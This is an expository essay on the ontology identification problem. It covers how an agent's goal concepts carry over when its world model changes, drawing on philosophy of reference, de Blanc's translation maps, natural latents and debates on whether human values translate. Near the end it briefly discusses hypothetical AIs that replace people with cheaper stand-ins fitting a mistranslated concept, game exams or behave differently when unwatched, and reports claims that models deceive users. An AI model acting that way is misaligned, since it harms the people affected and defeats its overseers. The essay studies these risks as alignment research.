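Putnam (1973) associates the definition view with ancient and medieval philosophers, who treated a concept as a list of properties. On this view, a concept applies to everything that has all the listed properties and to nothing else.

Putnam and Saul Kripke rejected this view for words such as "water" and "gold". On their account, people attach such a word to samples, and it then applies to everything of the same underlying kind, whatever anyone believes about that kind. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. He thought that a visitor in 1750, before chemists knew what water consists of, would have called the liquid "water" and been wrong.

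The role view comes from Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap, and the philosopher David Lewis gave it its standard form in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). It provides a method for finding out what an old word named.

1. Write down the old theory's claims that use the word.
2. Replace the word with a blank.
3. Look for something in the world that makes the claims true when it fills the blank.

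If *T*(*F*) stands for the old theory's claims about *F*, then *F* = ι*x* *T*(*x*), the one thing *x* that makes *T*(*x*) true. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, gives the example of atoms, which are whatever turn out to be the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, to differ from element to element, and to combine in simple whole-number ratios.

If exactly one thing fits the blank, the word names it. If nothing comes close, the word names nothing, as Lewis says of "phlogiston". If something nearly fits, Lewis is willing to let the word name the nearest fit. If several things fit, he says the word names nothing, although he thinks scientists can reasonably hope to avoid theories that allow this.

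### Plants and machines

On the definition view, the caretaker's goal was always about things that move by themselves. The caretaker should go on protecting machines and ignoring oaks, and the botanist who says oaks are alive is merely using the word "alive" differently. But then the caretaker was never mistaken about the vacuum cleaner, and it has no reason to think the botanist's lesson concerns its goal.

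On the examples view, the caretaker could have been mistaken. Suppose it learned "alive" from dogs and beetles. The vacuum cleaner is then like fool's gold, which people grouped with real gold because it looked similar. Plants are harder, because dogs and beetles are organisms as well as animals, and the samples alone don't determine which of these kinds the word applies to.

The role view applies only if the old theory linked life to more than movement. Suppose the caretaker believed that living things, and only living things, move by themselves, heal their own injuries and grow. No single property makes all three claims true.

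| Old claim about living things | True of self-moving things? | True of things that metabolise? |
|---|---|---|
| They alone move by themselves | Yes | No |
| They alone heal their own injuries | No | Yes |
| They alone grow | No | Yes |

Papineau reports a later suggestion by Lewis that a word names whatever makes most of the old claims true. Here that is metabolism, which makes the claims about healing and growth true but not the one about movement. Papineau would rather give some claims more weight than others, and if the claim about movement outweighs the other two together, the word names the other candidate instead.

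In the flood example from earlier sections, the caretaker can save either four animals and three machines or two animals and six plants. Which group the caretaker saves depends on which view it follows.

| View | Do plants count? | Do machines count? | Better rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | No | Yes | Animals and machines (7 to 2) |
| Examples, if the kind is "animal" | No | No | Animals and machines (4 to 2) |
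| Examples, if the kind is "organism" | Yes | No | Animals and plants (8 to 4) |
| Role, if all claims weigh the same | Yes | No | Animals and plants (8 to 4) |
| Role, if movement outweighs the rest | No | Yes | Animals and machines (7 to 2) |

Papineau objects that the examples view gives referents to words that seem to have none. "Phlogiston" would name deoxygenated gas, and "spirit possession" would name psychological disturbance, so an exorcist's goal would have been to treat psychological disturbance all along. He also objects that the view does not easily explain words such as "quark", which physicists introduced before they had any samples.

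The role view's weakness is that nobody has said which of the old claims matter. Papineau accepts this and argues that it is usually harmless. Some claims definitely belong to a word's definition, some definitely don't, and others perhaps do. If the same thing fits the definition with or without the doubtful claims, we needn't decide whether they belong. The caretaker could leave them undecided while it thought that the things that move are also the things that heal and grow, but not after it learned biology.

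Papineau doubts that there is a right way to remove the vagueness when a discovery makes it matter. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric and that electricity was a fluid too. They were wrong about both, but they now say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't. Papineau suspects that theorists keep an old word when they want to present themselves as continuing a tradition, and drop it when they want to break with one. This does physics no harm, since physicists can describe the same facts either way. But if the caretaker lets the choice of word decide what its goal protects, six plants could drown because of a preference about vocabulary.

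### What did "mass" refer to?

The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that an old word may have no single referent for us to discover. Newtonian physicists believed that an object's mass is the same for every observer, and that its momentum equals its mass times its velocity. In relativity no single quantity has both properties. Rest mass is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by velocity gives the wrong momentum. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum but increases with speed:

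relativistic mass = rest mass ÷ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *v* is the object's speed and *c* is the speed of light. At the Earth's orbital speed, the two masses differ by about five parts in a billion, so Newtonians had no practical reason to distinguish them. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 25 per cent greater.

Field concluded that the Newtonians' word "mass" was "partially referring" (the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's phrase) to both quantities. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. Otherwise, there is no fact of the matter about whether it is true.

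Field returned to the subject in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* with an older case. Before Newton, nobody distinguished mass from weight. A 10-kilogram rock on the Moon has more mass than a 5-kilogram rock on Earth but weighs about a third as much. Field thinks the way people used "heavier" before Newton doesn't determine which of these rocks is heavier. But a rock with both more mass and more weight than another is definitely heavier.

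A goal can be partly determinate in the same way. If the caretaker's word "alive" referred partly to self-movement and partly to metabolism, its goal definitely covered dogs and definitely excluded stones. The goal can also settle a choice involving doubtful cases if both readings favour the same option. Suppose the second rescue would save only two animals and one plant. The caretaker should then save the four animals and three machines, which is better whether machines count (7 to 2) or plants count (4 to 3). In the original flood, the two readings favour different options, so the old goal doesn't determine what to do.

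Giving each reading a probability of one half makes sense only if there is a hidden fact about which reading is correct. Some philosophers believe in such facts, a position Field finds "beyond belief". If he is right, equal weights may still be a fair compromise, but a caretaker who uses them has chosen a new goal rather than estimated the old one. Under equal weights, animals would be worth 1 each, and plants and machines 0.5 each, so the caretaker would save the animals and machines by 5.5 to 5.

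Another philosopher, Steve Leeds, accepts that words in abandoned theories can be indeterminate but denies that our own words can be. Field replies that history makes this hard to believe. Newton separated mass from weight, and then Einstein showed that "mass" was itself ambiguous. The caretaker should expect "metabolises" to turn out to be ambiguous one day too. A virus, for example, has no metabolism of its own but uses its host's.

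### The diamond maker

The first section mentioned an imaginary agent that makes diamonds. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, from an online encyclopedia that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started, uses this agent because its goal looks easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

The designer may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, since physicists could always find something beneath quarks. Even a designer who did know might be unable to find diamond in the learner's model, which need not have any part labelled "carbon". According to the essay, this second problem is likely to arise first, because a learner will probably discover a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers that they consist of something unexpected.

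If this agent can only consider worlds built from classical atoms, it behaves exactly as if it cared only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon, so it places no value on real diamonds.

The essay suggests two alternatives. A learner could identify diamonds as the causes of pictures that its designers have labelled "diamond", which is a version of the examples view. Or it could search its model for a structure, such as things that have six parts of each of three kinds and are each bound to four similar things. This resembles the role view, and the learner could repeat the search whenever its model changed.

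Neither method removes every ambiguity. The causes of a picture of a diamond include the camera as well as the diamond. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, so a diamond maker that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts. Arbital recommends that the learner ask its programmers about such cases instead of pursuing a mixture of all the possible meanings. But if the learner's concept of a programmer is stated in terms of atoms, a change in its model of physics could leave it unable to identify its programmers.

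A commenter on the essay objects that this last problem is artificial, because a learner that worked out from experience what a programmer is could do so again after changing its model of physics. The objection seems right about finding familiar things in a new model. It doesn't help with carbon-14, because the learner could know everything about the atom and still not know whether its goal included carbon-14.

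### Rescuing the utility function

Yudkowsky proposes in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* that if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should value that other thing in the same way unless you have a reason not to.

Yudkowsky's example is a person who values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The person could despair because the universe contains no fundamental heat. Yudkowsky thinks they should instead conclude that warmth is real and consists of moving particles. Physics describes what heat consists of, but it doesn't support the value judgment that only fundamental heat can matter.

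He doesn't think logic compels anyone to accept this. Someone who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as someone who came to value particle motion. He is appealing to people who are still confused and would presumably rather care about something than nothing.

The default works best when the old concept corresponds neatly to one new thing. Yudkowsky admits that someone who had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers together with the heat of fires would need a more complicated rescue. The caretaker has this problem because "alive" combined movement with metabolism, and neither consists of the other.

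For values that rest on a factual mistake, he suggests going back to the feelings that came before the mistake. Someone who thought warmth was valuable because of caloric should return to their original liking for warmth, rather than look for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. Similarly, someone who believed that goodness is whatever God commands, and who loses their faith, can return to the moral feelings that made the theory attractive.

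Yudkowsky also describes drawbacks to going back. Few people would call "all sapient beings should have rights" a mere feeling, and babies aren't born believing it. People may have reached it partly through beliefs he considers false, such as that God created all souls equal. Discarding every value with a mistake in its history could mean losing some of the best ones. He leaves open which moral theories a person should keep.

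The caretaker could try to recall what it cared about before it decided that living things are the ones that move. If it cared about animals' distress, its goal covers neither oaks nor vacuum cleaners. If movement itself attracted it, its goal does cover vacuum cleaners. This method is useful only if the caretaker cared about things before it had the concept, which may not be true of a designed agent.

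### Wei Dai's doubts

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Dai asks why we should expect human values to survive a change of world model. People's everyday model has "self", "other people" and "dumb matter" as basic categories, and it treats pain almost as a label attached to a person. Evolution produced this model without preparing people to replace it with a physical one. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept only a principled way of carrying their values over to a physical model, and there may not be one. Dai suggests that nihilism might be a reasonable response if there isn't.

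In *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Dai adds that human values seem incomplete even in the everyday model. When Dai tries to evaluate outcomes that involve unimaginably large numbers of people, Dai's answer is "I don't know". People also make decisions in several ways, for instance by calculating consequences or by asking what a good doctor would do. Someone who replaces one method with another may lose values that existed only in the first.

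One reader replied that the problem has too many solutions. Many translations would leave the change-collecting robot collecting change in its old surroundings, and this is a problem only if we insist that a single translation be correct. The reply doesn't quite answer Dai's worry about arbitrariness, because having many solutions is what makes the choice among them arbitrary. But Field's account limits that arbitrariness. A person who can't say whether an uploaded copy of a mind counts as "someone" can still be sure that their neighbour does, so arbitrariness in borderline cases is a poor reason to give up a value in clear ones.

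### When is someone dead?

The change from heart death to brain death, the first section's example of refinement, is a real case for testing the three answers. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, distinguishes changes in a model's level of detail from changes in the circumstances in which people use a concept. Death is mostly a case of changed circumstances. Until the 1950s, a person's heartbeat, breathing and brain function all stopped within minutes of one another. Then hospitals began to use mechanical ventilators, which could keep oxygen flowing to the heart after the brain had permanently stopped working.

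In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed treating irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The patient had to be unresponsive, without reflexes and unable to breathe unaided. Doctors were to repeat the tests after 24 hours and rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs. The committee justified the change by arguing that such patients were a burden on families and hospitals and that the old criterion could cause controversy over organs for transplantation, but neither reason shows that the patients are dead.

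A US presidential commission supplied the missing argument in 1981: death had always been the end of the organism as an integrated whole. It argued that the heart and lungs mattered as parts of that whole, which the brain coordinates, so a body without a working brain is only a collection of organs that a machine keeps going. The commission recommended a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, under which a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Every state now accepts both tests in some form.

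The law therefore kept the old test for most deaths, along with the ideas that death is irreversible and happens to the whole organism. It gave up the assumption that anyone with a beating heart is alive.

| View of the old concept | "Dead" picked out | Is a ventilated patient with no brain function dead? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Permanent loss of heartbeat and breathing | No, while the heart beats |
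| Examples | The condition of earlier corpses | Unclear, because corpses had lost both heart and brain function |
| Role in biology | The end of the organism as a whole | Yes, if the body needs the brain to hold it together |
| Role in society | The point at which treatment stops and mourning begins | Yes, if people agree to treat it as that point |

The neurologist Alan Shewmon once accepted the biological argument but later challenged it. He collected about 175 cases in which the body survived for at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death. One boy's body survived for more than 14 years. Such bodies can heal wounds, fight infections and grow, and some have sustained a pregnancy. Shewmon concluded that the brain doesn't create the body's unity and that these patients are alive.

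In 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics largely conceded his point about integration, but most of its members still supported the brain criterion. They now argued that an organism must engage with its surroundings, and that a patient with neither consciousness nor any drive to breathe no longer does. The new argument may simply be better, but when people keep a conclusion after losing their main reason for it, the conclusion may have rested on something else. Here that could be the need for organs and for a time to stop treatment, which had existed since 1968.

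Others think the revision didn't go far enough. The philosopher Robert Veatch argued that a person dies with the permanent loss of consciousness, even if the brain stem still works. In 2025 the cardiologist Sandeep Jauhar and two colleagues made a similar proposal in the *New York Times*, partly to increase the supply of organs. But some Orthodox Jews and other religious believers reject brain death, and New Jersey lets them refuse a declaration of brain death on religious grounds. In 2013 doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she went through puberty on a ventilator, and her heart stopped in 2018.

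Medical practice also differs from the law. The law requires the loss of all brain functions, but in some patients who meet the usual tests, the hypothalamus still releases hormones. Guidelines issued in 2023 by the American Academy of Neurology and other medical societies allow doctors to declare these patients dead anyway. The Uniform Law Commission tried to revise the act but paused its work that year because its members couldn't agree.

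The physician Robert Truog and the bioethicist Franklin Miller agree with Shewmon that brain-dead patients are alive, but argue that doctors may still withdraw treatment and, with consent, take organs. Doctors could use the old concept of death to answer several practical questions at once because the facts it relied on almost always occurred together. Now that they don't, Truog and Miller would answer each question separately. The caretaker could do the same by asking what it owes to things that metabolise and what it owes to things that move, without first deciding which of them are alive.

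## How can a utility function be translated into a new model?

An artificial learner that replaces its world model can't plan until it has a way to apply its old utility function to the new model's states. Researchers have looked for ways to calculate this translation, usually with a translation map, which is a function from states of the new model to states of the old one. The learner then gives each new state the utility of the old state it maps to.

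### De Blanc's method

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states, which the learner does not observe directly. At each step the learner acts, the world enters a hidden state, and the learner receives a sensor reading. The new state depends on the action and the previous state, and the reading depends only on the new state. Both can involve chance.

Such a model has a matrix *T*ˣ for each action *x*, giving the probability of moving from any state to any other. It also has a matrix *A*, giving the probability of each reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

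The translation map φ is probabilistic, so a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. The translated utility function is *U* ∘ φ, which means applying φ first and then the old utility function *U*. For a new state *s*, this gives

(*U* ∘ φ)(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × *U*(*t*)

where the sum runs over the old states *t*. If a new state corresponds with probability 0.7 to an old state worth 1, and with probability 0.3 to an old state worth 0, its utility is 0.7.

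De Blanc wants φ to meet three requirements:

- It depends on the structure of the two models and ignores the names of their states.
- If the models have exactly the same structure, φ pairs each state with its counterpart.
- If they have nearly the same structure, φ comes close to pairing states one to one.

The third requirement matters most. De Blanc expects it to apply often, because two good models of the same reality should resemble each other.

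To measure how well a map works, he adds a second map from old states to new ones, called φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. The learner can predict an action's effect in the new model directly, or it can translate its present state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the result back. If the maps are good, the two predictions are close. The old model should also predict the new model's sensor readings through φ, and the new model should be able to stand in for the old one in the same way.

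De Blanc scores each comparison by Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) log(*P*(*i*)/*Q*(*i*)). This is zero when the distribution *Q* matches *P*, and it is large when *Q* gives a low probability to something that *P* treats as likely. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. He then looks for the pair of maps that minimises

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

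The formula printed in his paper has an extra map in both terms about readings, which makes the matrix sizes inconsistent. The terms shown here follow his description in words instead.

He imagines that a programmer would write a utility function for one model they understand. Before anyone switched the learner on, a computer would translate that function into every other model the learner might adopt.

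### A corridor that turns out longer

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, but stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places.

| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | Translated utility |
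|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, which is what most people would say.

The sensor readings determine how the two ends are matched. Only old place 4 produces the reading "right end", so matching new place 5 with any other old place would make the old model worse at predicting what the agent sees there. The three inner places in the new model all produce the reading "neither", so they can be distinguished only by the effects of stepping left and right. New place 2 is one step from the left end, like old place 2, and new place 4 is one step from the right end, like old place 3. The middle place is equally far from both ends, so it is split about equally between old places 2 and 3.

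De Blanc mentions one other answer that is just about plausible, that the agent should stand one step short of the right end. Old place 4 was the end of the corridor, but it was also three steps from the left wall, and in the new corridor that position is place 4. If the designer wanted the agent beside a door three steps from the left wall, the map sends the agent to the wrong place. Nothing in the old model could have shown which description the designer had in mind.

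He also reports that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is accurate when translating from the old model to the new one and back: the ends return almost exactly, and each inner place returns as itself about 85 per cent of the time. It overstates the recovery when starting from the new model, since the new middle place returns as itself only 28 per cent of the time and otherwise nearly always as one of its neighbours.

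The program that found these maps started from random values and kept making small improvements. It sometimes got stuck at inferior solutions, so De Blanc reports the best of ten runs. He says the method is too slow for large models and works only for models of this kind. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, or two models whose time steps differ in length. He also wonders whether it is right to separate uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about the state of the world. A designer could instead use a single model, assign utilities to some of its states and have the agent generalise to the rest.

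Another limit is that the quantity De Blanc minimises does not include the utility function, so the map is the same whatever the agent wants. The map groups states that are alike for prediction, even if the goal depends entirely on the difference between them.

### Matching the caretaker's models

Suppose the caretaker can observe only whether things move. Animals and machines then look the same to it as the self-movers in its old model, and plants look the same as everything else in that model. The map therefore gives animals and machines the self-movers' utility of 1, and plants a utility of 0. In the flood, the caretaker saves the four animals and three machines.

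More observations can change this result, though not always sensibly. Suppose a second sensor detects whether a thing gives off carbon dioxide in the dark, as animals and plants do, so both models have to predict this reading too. Suppose also that two caretakers have the same goal, but their old models make slightly different predictions.

- The first caretaker expects a self-mover to be moving 99 per cent of the time and giving off the gas 80 per cent of the time. For other things it expects 1 per cent and 20 per cent.
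- The second allows for more rest, and expects a self-mover to be moving 80 per cent of the time but giving off the gas 99 per cent of the time. It expects other things to be moving 20 per cent of the time, because wind or people push them, and giving off the gas 1 per cent of the time.

A plant stays still and gives off the gas, while a machine moves and gives off none. If movement and gas are independent within each old class, the old models assign these readings the following probabilities.

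| Old model | Old class | Plant's reading | Machine's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First caretaker | Self-mover | 0.8% | 19.8% |
| First caretaker | Anything else | 19.8% | 0.8% |
| Second caretaker | Self-mover | 19.8% | 0.8% |
| Second caretaker | Anything else | 0.8% | 19.8% |

Nothing in this example changes from one kind of thing to another, so the match depends on the readings. The first caretaker keeps protecting machines and ignores plants. The second protects plants and stops protecting machines, because in its old model an oak looks like an animal at rest and a vacuum cleaner looks like an object somebody has pushed. The formula compares one reading at a time, so the oak's century at rest doesn't affect the match.

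Neither caretaker had an opinion about whether giving off carbon dioxide matters. Their values diverged because movement was the more reliable sign in one caretaker's old model, while carbon dioxide was more reliable in the other's. It is hard to see why this difference in how they made predictions should decide which things are worth saving.

The map makes each new utility an average of old ones, so no state in the new model can have a higher utility than the best old state or a lower one than the worst. This becomes a problem when the new model contains outcomes with no old counterpart.

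### Mediation and redundancy

De Blanc's method always returns some map, however poor. *Natural Latents*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, examines when a learner can be certain in advance that a concept will translate. This is hard because, as Quine pointed out, two models can make all the same predictions and still have quite different internal structures.

A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* gives the example of a mixed bed of tulips and sunflowers. The sunflowers are tall and yellow and the tulips short and red, so knowing a flower's colour helps in guessing its height. "Species" is a latent variable that explains the connection. A natural latent has to meet two conditions, for observations *X*₁ and *X*₂ and a latent variable Λ:

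- **Mediation.** Once you know Λ, learning *X*₁ tells you nothing more about *X*₂. Among sunflowers alone, colour is no help in guessing height.
- **Redundancy.** Either observation is enough to work out Λ. A red flower must be a tulip, and so must a short one.

Mediation ensures that Λ contains everything the two observations share, and redundancy ensures that it contains nothing else. A constant would pass the redundancy test trivially, but it contains none of what the observations share. A complete record of both observations would mediate between them, but one observation alone isn't enough to reconstruct it.

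Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Measuring either of two small regions some distance apart gives nearly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Once you know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no information about the molecules in the other, so temperature also mediates between the regions.

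### Why a natural latent must translate

Suppose one learner has a concept Λ′ that is redundant across two observations, and another learner explains those observations with a latent Λ that mediates between them. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Λ determines Λ′. The proof is one paragraph long when both conditions hold exactly.

Because Λ′ is redundant, it can be worked out from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone, and the two answers always agree. Because Λ mediates, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once the value of Λ is fixed, and so are the two answers. Independent answers can ​always agree only if there is just one possible answer. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being "hot" and a 10 per cent chance of being "cold", they would disagree 18 per cent of the time. So for each value of Λ there is only one possible value of Λ′, and someone who knows Λ can work out Λ′.

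This result leads to the main theorem, which involves two learners that the paper calls Alice and Bob. They can also be understood as one learner before and after it changes its model. Both give *X*₁ and *X*₂ the same probabilities, and each has a latent that mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

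The "if" follows directly, because Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates. For the "only if", Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent. It mediates because, once *X*₁ is known, *X*₂ provides no further information about it. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also have used *X*₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of *X*₂ as well, which makes it redundant.

A function from Bob's latent to Alice's maps from the new model to the old one, as φ does. A learner that has stated its goal in terms of a natural latent can therefore keep the goal through any change of model that meets the assumptions. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other, so the two are the same concept under different names. The learner still has to find the translation, because the theorem guarantees only that one exists.

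### How much error can the theorem tolerate?

Few real concepts meet the conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and each redundancy condition by at most ε₂, then knowing the new concept leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the old one.

In one worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats the exercise. The two results usually match, and knowing the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. The tosses are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. By the theorem, knowing the bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

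That is an average, and most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair, for which the majority could be either heads or tails. A learner could use the translation for years without meeting such a coin. But a learner that pursues a goal hard tends to create unusual situations, and an average over ordinary situations is weak evidence of how well the goal translates in unusual ones.

There is also a looser kind of natural latent, called stochastic. The comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post from August 2025, give the example of a room's temperature, which affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. Once you have looked at the mirror, looking at the skin tells you almost nothing more about the temperature. But you still don't know the temperature, so it isn't redundant in the strict sense. A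 cruder variable, such as whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror, might be.

The post claimed to prove that whenever a stochastic latent exists, a strict one exists that is nearly as accurate. This mattered because stochastic latents are easier to find in data. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report that they spent about 20 hours working through the proof and found a fatal flaw. The flaw didn't affect the translation theorem, which concerns strict latents, but nobody knew how often the theorem would apply.

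David Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, repaired the result with a computer-checked proof after about a month of work with language models. The strict latent's total error is at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's. That multiple was 1,771 in the first version, but people in the comments soon lowered it to 96 and found that it can't be below about 1.95. With a multiple of 96, a stochastic latent with an error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a strict one with an error of up to 0.96 bits, which is almost no guarantee for a yes-or-no concept. A multiple of 2 would lower that limit to 0.02 bits, which would be an excellent guarantee.

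### What the theorem assumes

A natural latent does not always exist. An exact one exists only if both observations reveal the same fact and are independent given that fact. If colour and height varied smoothly together across a single species, neither would reveal such a fact, so there would be no concept to which the theorem applied.

*A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) describes Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which covers more cases. The theory allows many latents at once, arranged from broad to narrow, each attached only to the observations it helps to explain. In the summary's example, a set of points forms four clusters in two groups, and a good model has separate variables for the groups and the clusters. If two learners both organise their models perfectly by this standard, each concept, taken together with all the broader ones above it,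 matches across the two models. The theorem about natural latents is a special case. In this more general setting, a single narrow concept need not match by itself. Someone might be able to recover the old concept "dog" only from the new concepts of dog, animal and living thing combined.

Both learners must also give the observations *X*₁ and *X*₂ the same probabilities, though they can disagree about everything else. This rules out some of the cases in which a learner most needs help, since people often change their model because the old one made bad predictions. In the corridor, the old model predicts that it takes three steps to get from the left end to the right end, and the new model predicts four. De Blanc's method can still be applied, but the maps get a worse score. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies only to parts of the world that the old model predicted correctly, as Newton's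 theory did for most of the solar system.

The theorem also doesn't cover a change in the world itself. The guide to natural latents gives the example that if somebody painted every tulip blue, "short and red" would no longer be a good way to pick out tulips. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems have this kind of effect on the words people use to state values. When millions of people write with AI, honesty raises the question of who wrote a text, which hardly came up before. Likewise, "transparency" splits into two ideas once a system can give a fluent but false explanation of itself. The paper concludes that retraining a system on new human preferences won't help, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong, since people can describe a new case without using the disputed word, but it is a real problem for anyone who collects only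 labels. For example, asking a thousand people whether a robot vacuum cleaner is "alive" would not show whether they want the caretaker to save it.

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem gives no reason to attach the goal to one concept rather than another. In the caretaker's simplified world, suppose the two observations are whether a thing moves by itself on Monday and whether it does so on Tuesday. "Self-moving" is then a natural latent, because either day reveals it and it accounts for the whole connection between the two observations. If the observations are instead whether a thing heals and whether it grows, "metabolises" is a natural latent for the same reason. The theorem guarantees that both concepts will carry over into any suitable new model, so it doesn't answer the last section's question about what the old goal referred to.

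### Do human values translate?

Temperature and species describe things that any observer could measure, but many value concepts don't seem to. The guide to natural latents gives "things that are polite to do in Victorian society" as an example of a less natural category, because someone who didn't know the culture would struggle to learn it from a few examples.

*Natural Latents* offers some reasons for optimism about translating concepts in general. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of its likely meanings before hearing it. Artificial neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognise, and separately trained networks tend to develop similar ones. But the evidence from networks is weaker than it looks, because they mostly learn from text and pictures that people made.

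Wentworth thinks he and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about the dangers of AI largely because they disagree about this question. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he guesses that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds in the same environment come to use much the same concepts. If the hypothesis fails badly, Wentworth agrees that the outlook is terrible. An AI told to keep humans alive would be working with its own concept of a human, and it might replace people with something that fits that concept but takes fewer resources. Instructions would also fail, because the AI couldn't represent what they meant. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being basically right about this.

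Yudkowsky's reply is milder than the view Wentworth attributes to him. He expects an AI's concepts to resemble ours where they serve only to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts about actions, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is one of these, because what counts as easy depends on who is trying. He thinks human values and corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, are both heavily reflective. He also thinks the main disagreement is probably about whether current training methods could reliably aim an AI at a goal, even if a good translation existed. Wentworth replies that he doesn't expect they could either.

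One commenter objected that a learner can always translate a reflective concept by including the person in the model. "Easy to understand" becomes "easy for this person to understand", which is a fact about the world. Another expected any system that predicts people well to represent their values, because values explain so much of what people do, but said the system need not share those values. Both replies seem right, though limited. Pain depends on the inner workings of whoever feels it, but a person's face and words both reveal it, which is roughly what redundancy requires.

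Wentworth describes an extreme case in which such a model might still not be enough. The AI in his example predicts everything by simulating quantum fields. Its simulation includes people, but it never uses the concept of a person. To pass an exam, it works out which sounds or marks will lead the examiner to award points. A commenter suggested that this AI could still find out what people mean by "company" or "acceptable" by predicting how they would answer questions. Another replied that this works as long as somebody is there to answer. Once the AI acts where nobody is watching, the "person" in "what would a person accept?" refers to something in its own model, and training may never have tested whether that thing resembles a person. Wentworth says he is playing devil's advocate, and nobody expects a real AI to simulate quantum fields, but the example shows that an AI can predict people's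 reactions without having a translated goal.

In *Dialogue* (2026), Gabriel Alfour and the AI researcher davidad debate whether good, the most general value concept, is a natural abstraction. Davidad thinks language models came to understand good sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and now do more than copy human opinions. He thinks this happened because the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent. Alfour thinks neither people nor machines have found such a concept. In his view, human morality works in familiar situations but fails badly outside them, and models give contradictory moral answers depending on the question's phrasing.

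Davidad and Alfour agree that models often deceive their users. Davidad compares the models to a calculus student who understands the main idea but still makes mistakes in exams. Alfour replies that if morality were like calculus, there would be classes of solved moral problems and a standard definition of the subject. Davidad points out that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral, and he counts the rule of law and the rights to life and property as similar early results. Alfour answers that those rights come with so many qualifications that nobody can claim to understand them.

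Davidad's evidence is mostly his own long conversations with language models. He accepts that this should make some people suspicious, and Alfour argues that anyone who spends that much time with a source of opinions gradually adapts to it. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, Ivan Vendrov calls the exchange strange because davidad, who had earlier worked on one of the most complete plans for guarding against AI catastrophe, now thinks that AI systems would become better by improving themselves. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a second conversation, between Vals and davidad, reports that davidad finds it unlikely that scaled-up language models would kill everyone. These are large conclusions to base on impressions. In *Dialogue*, he does make one prediction that people can check, which is that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas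 will have dissolved by 2032.

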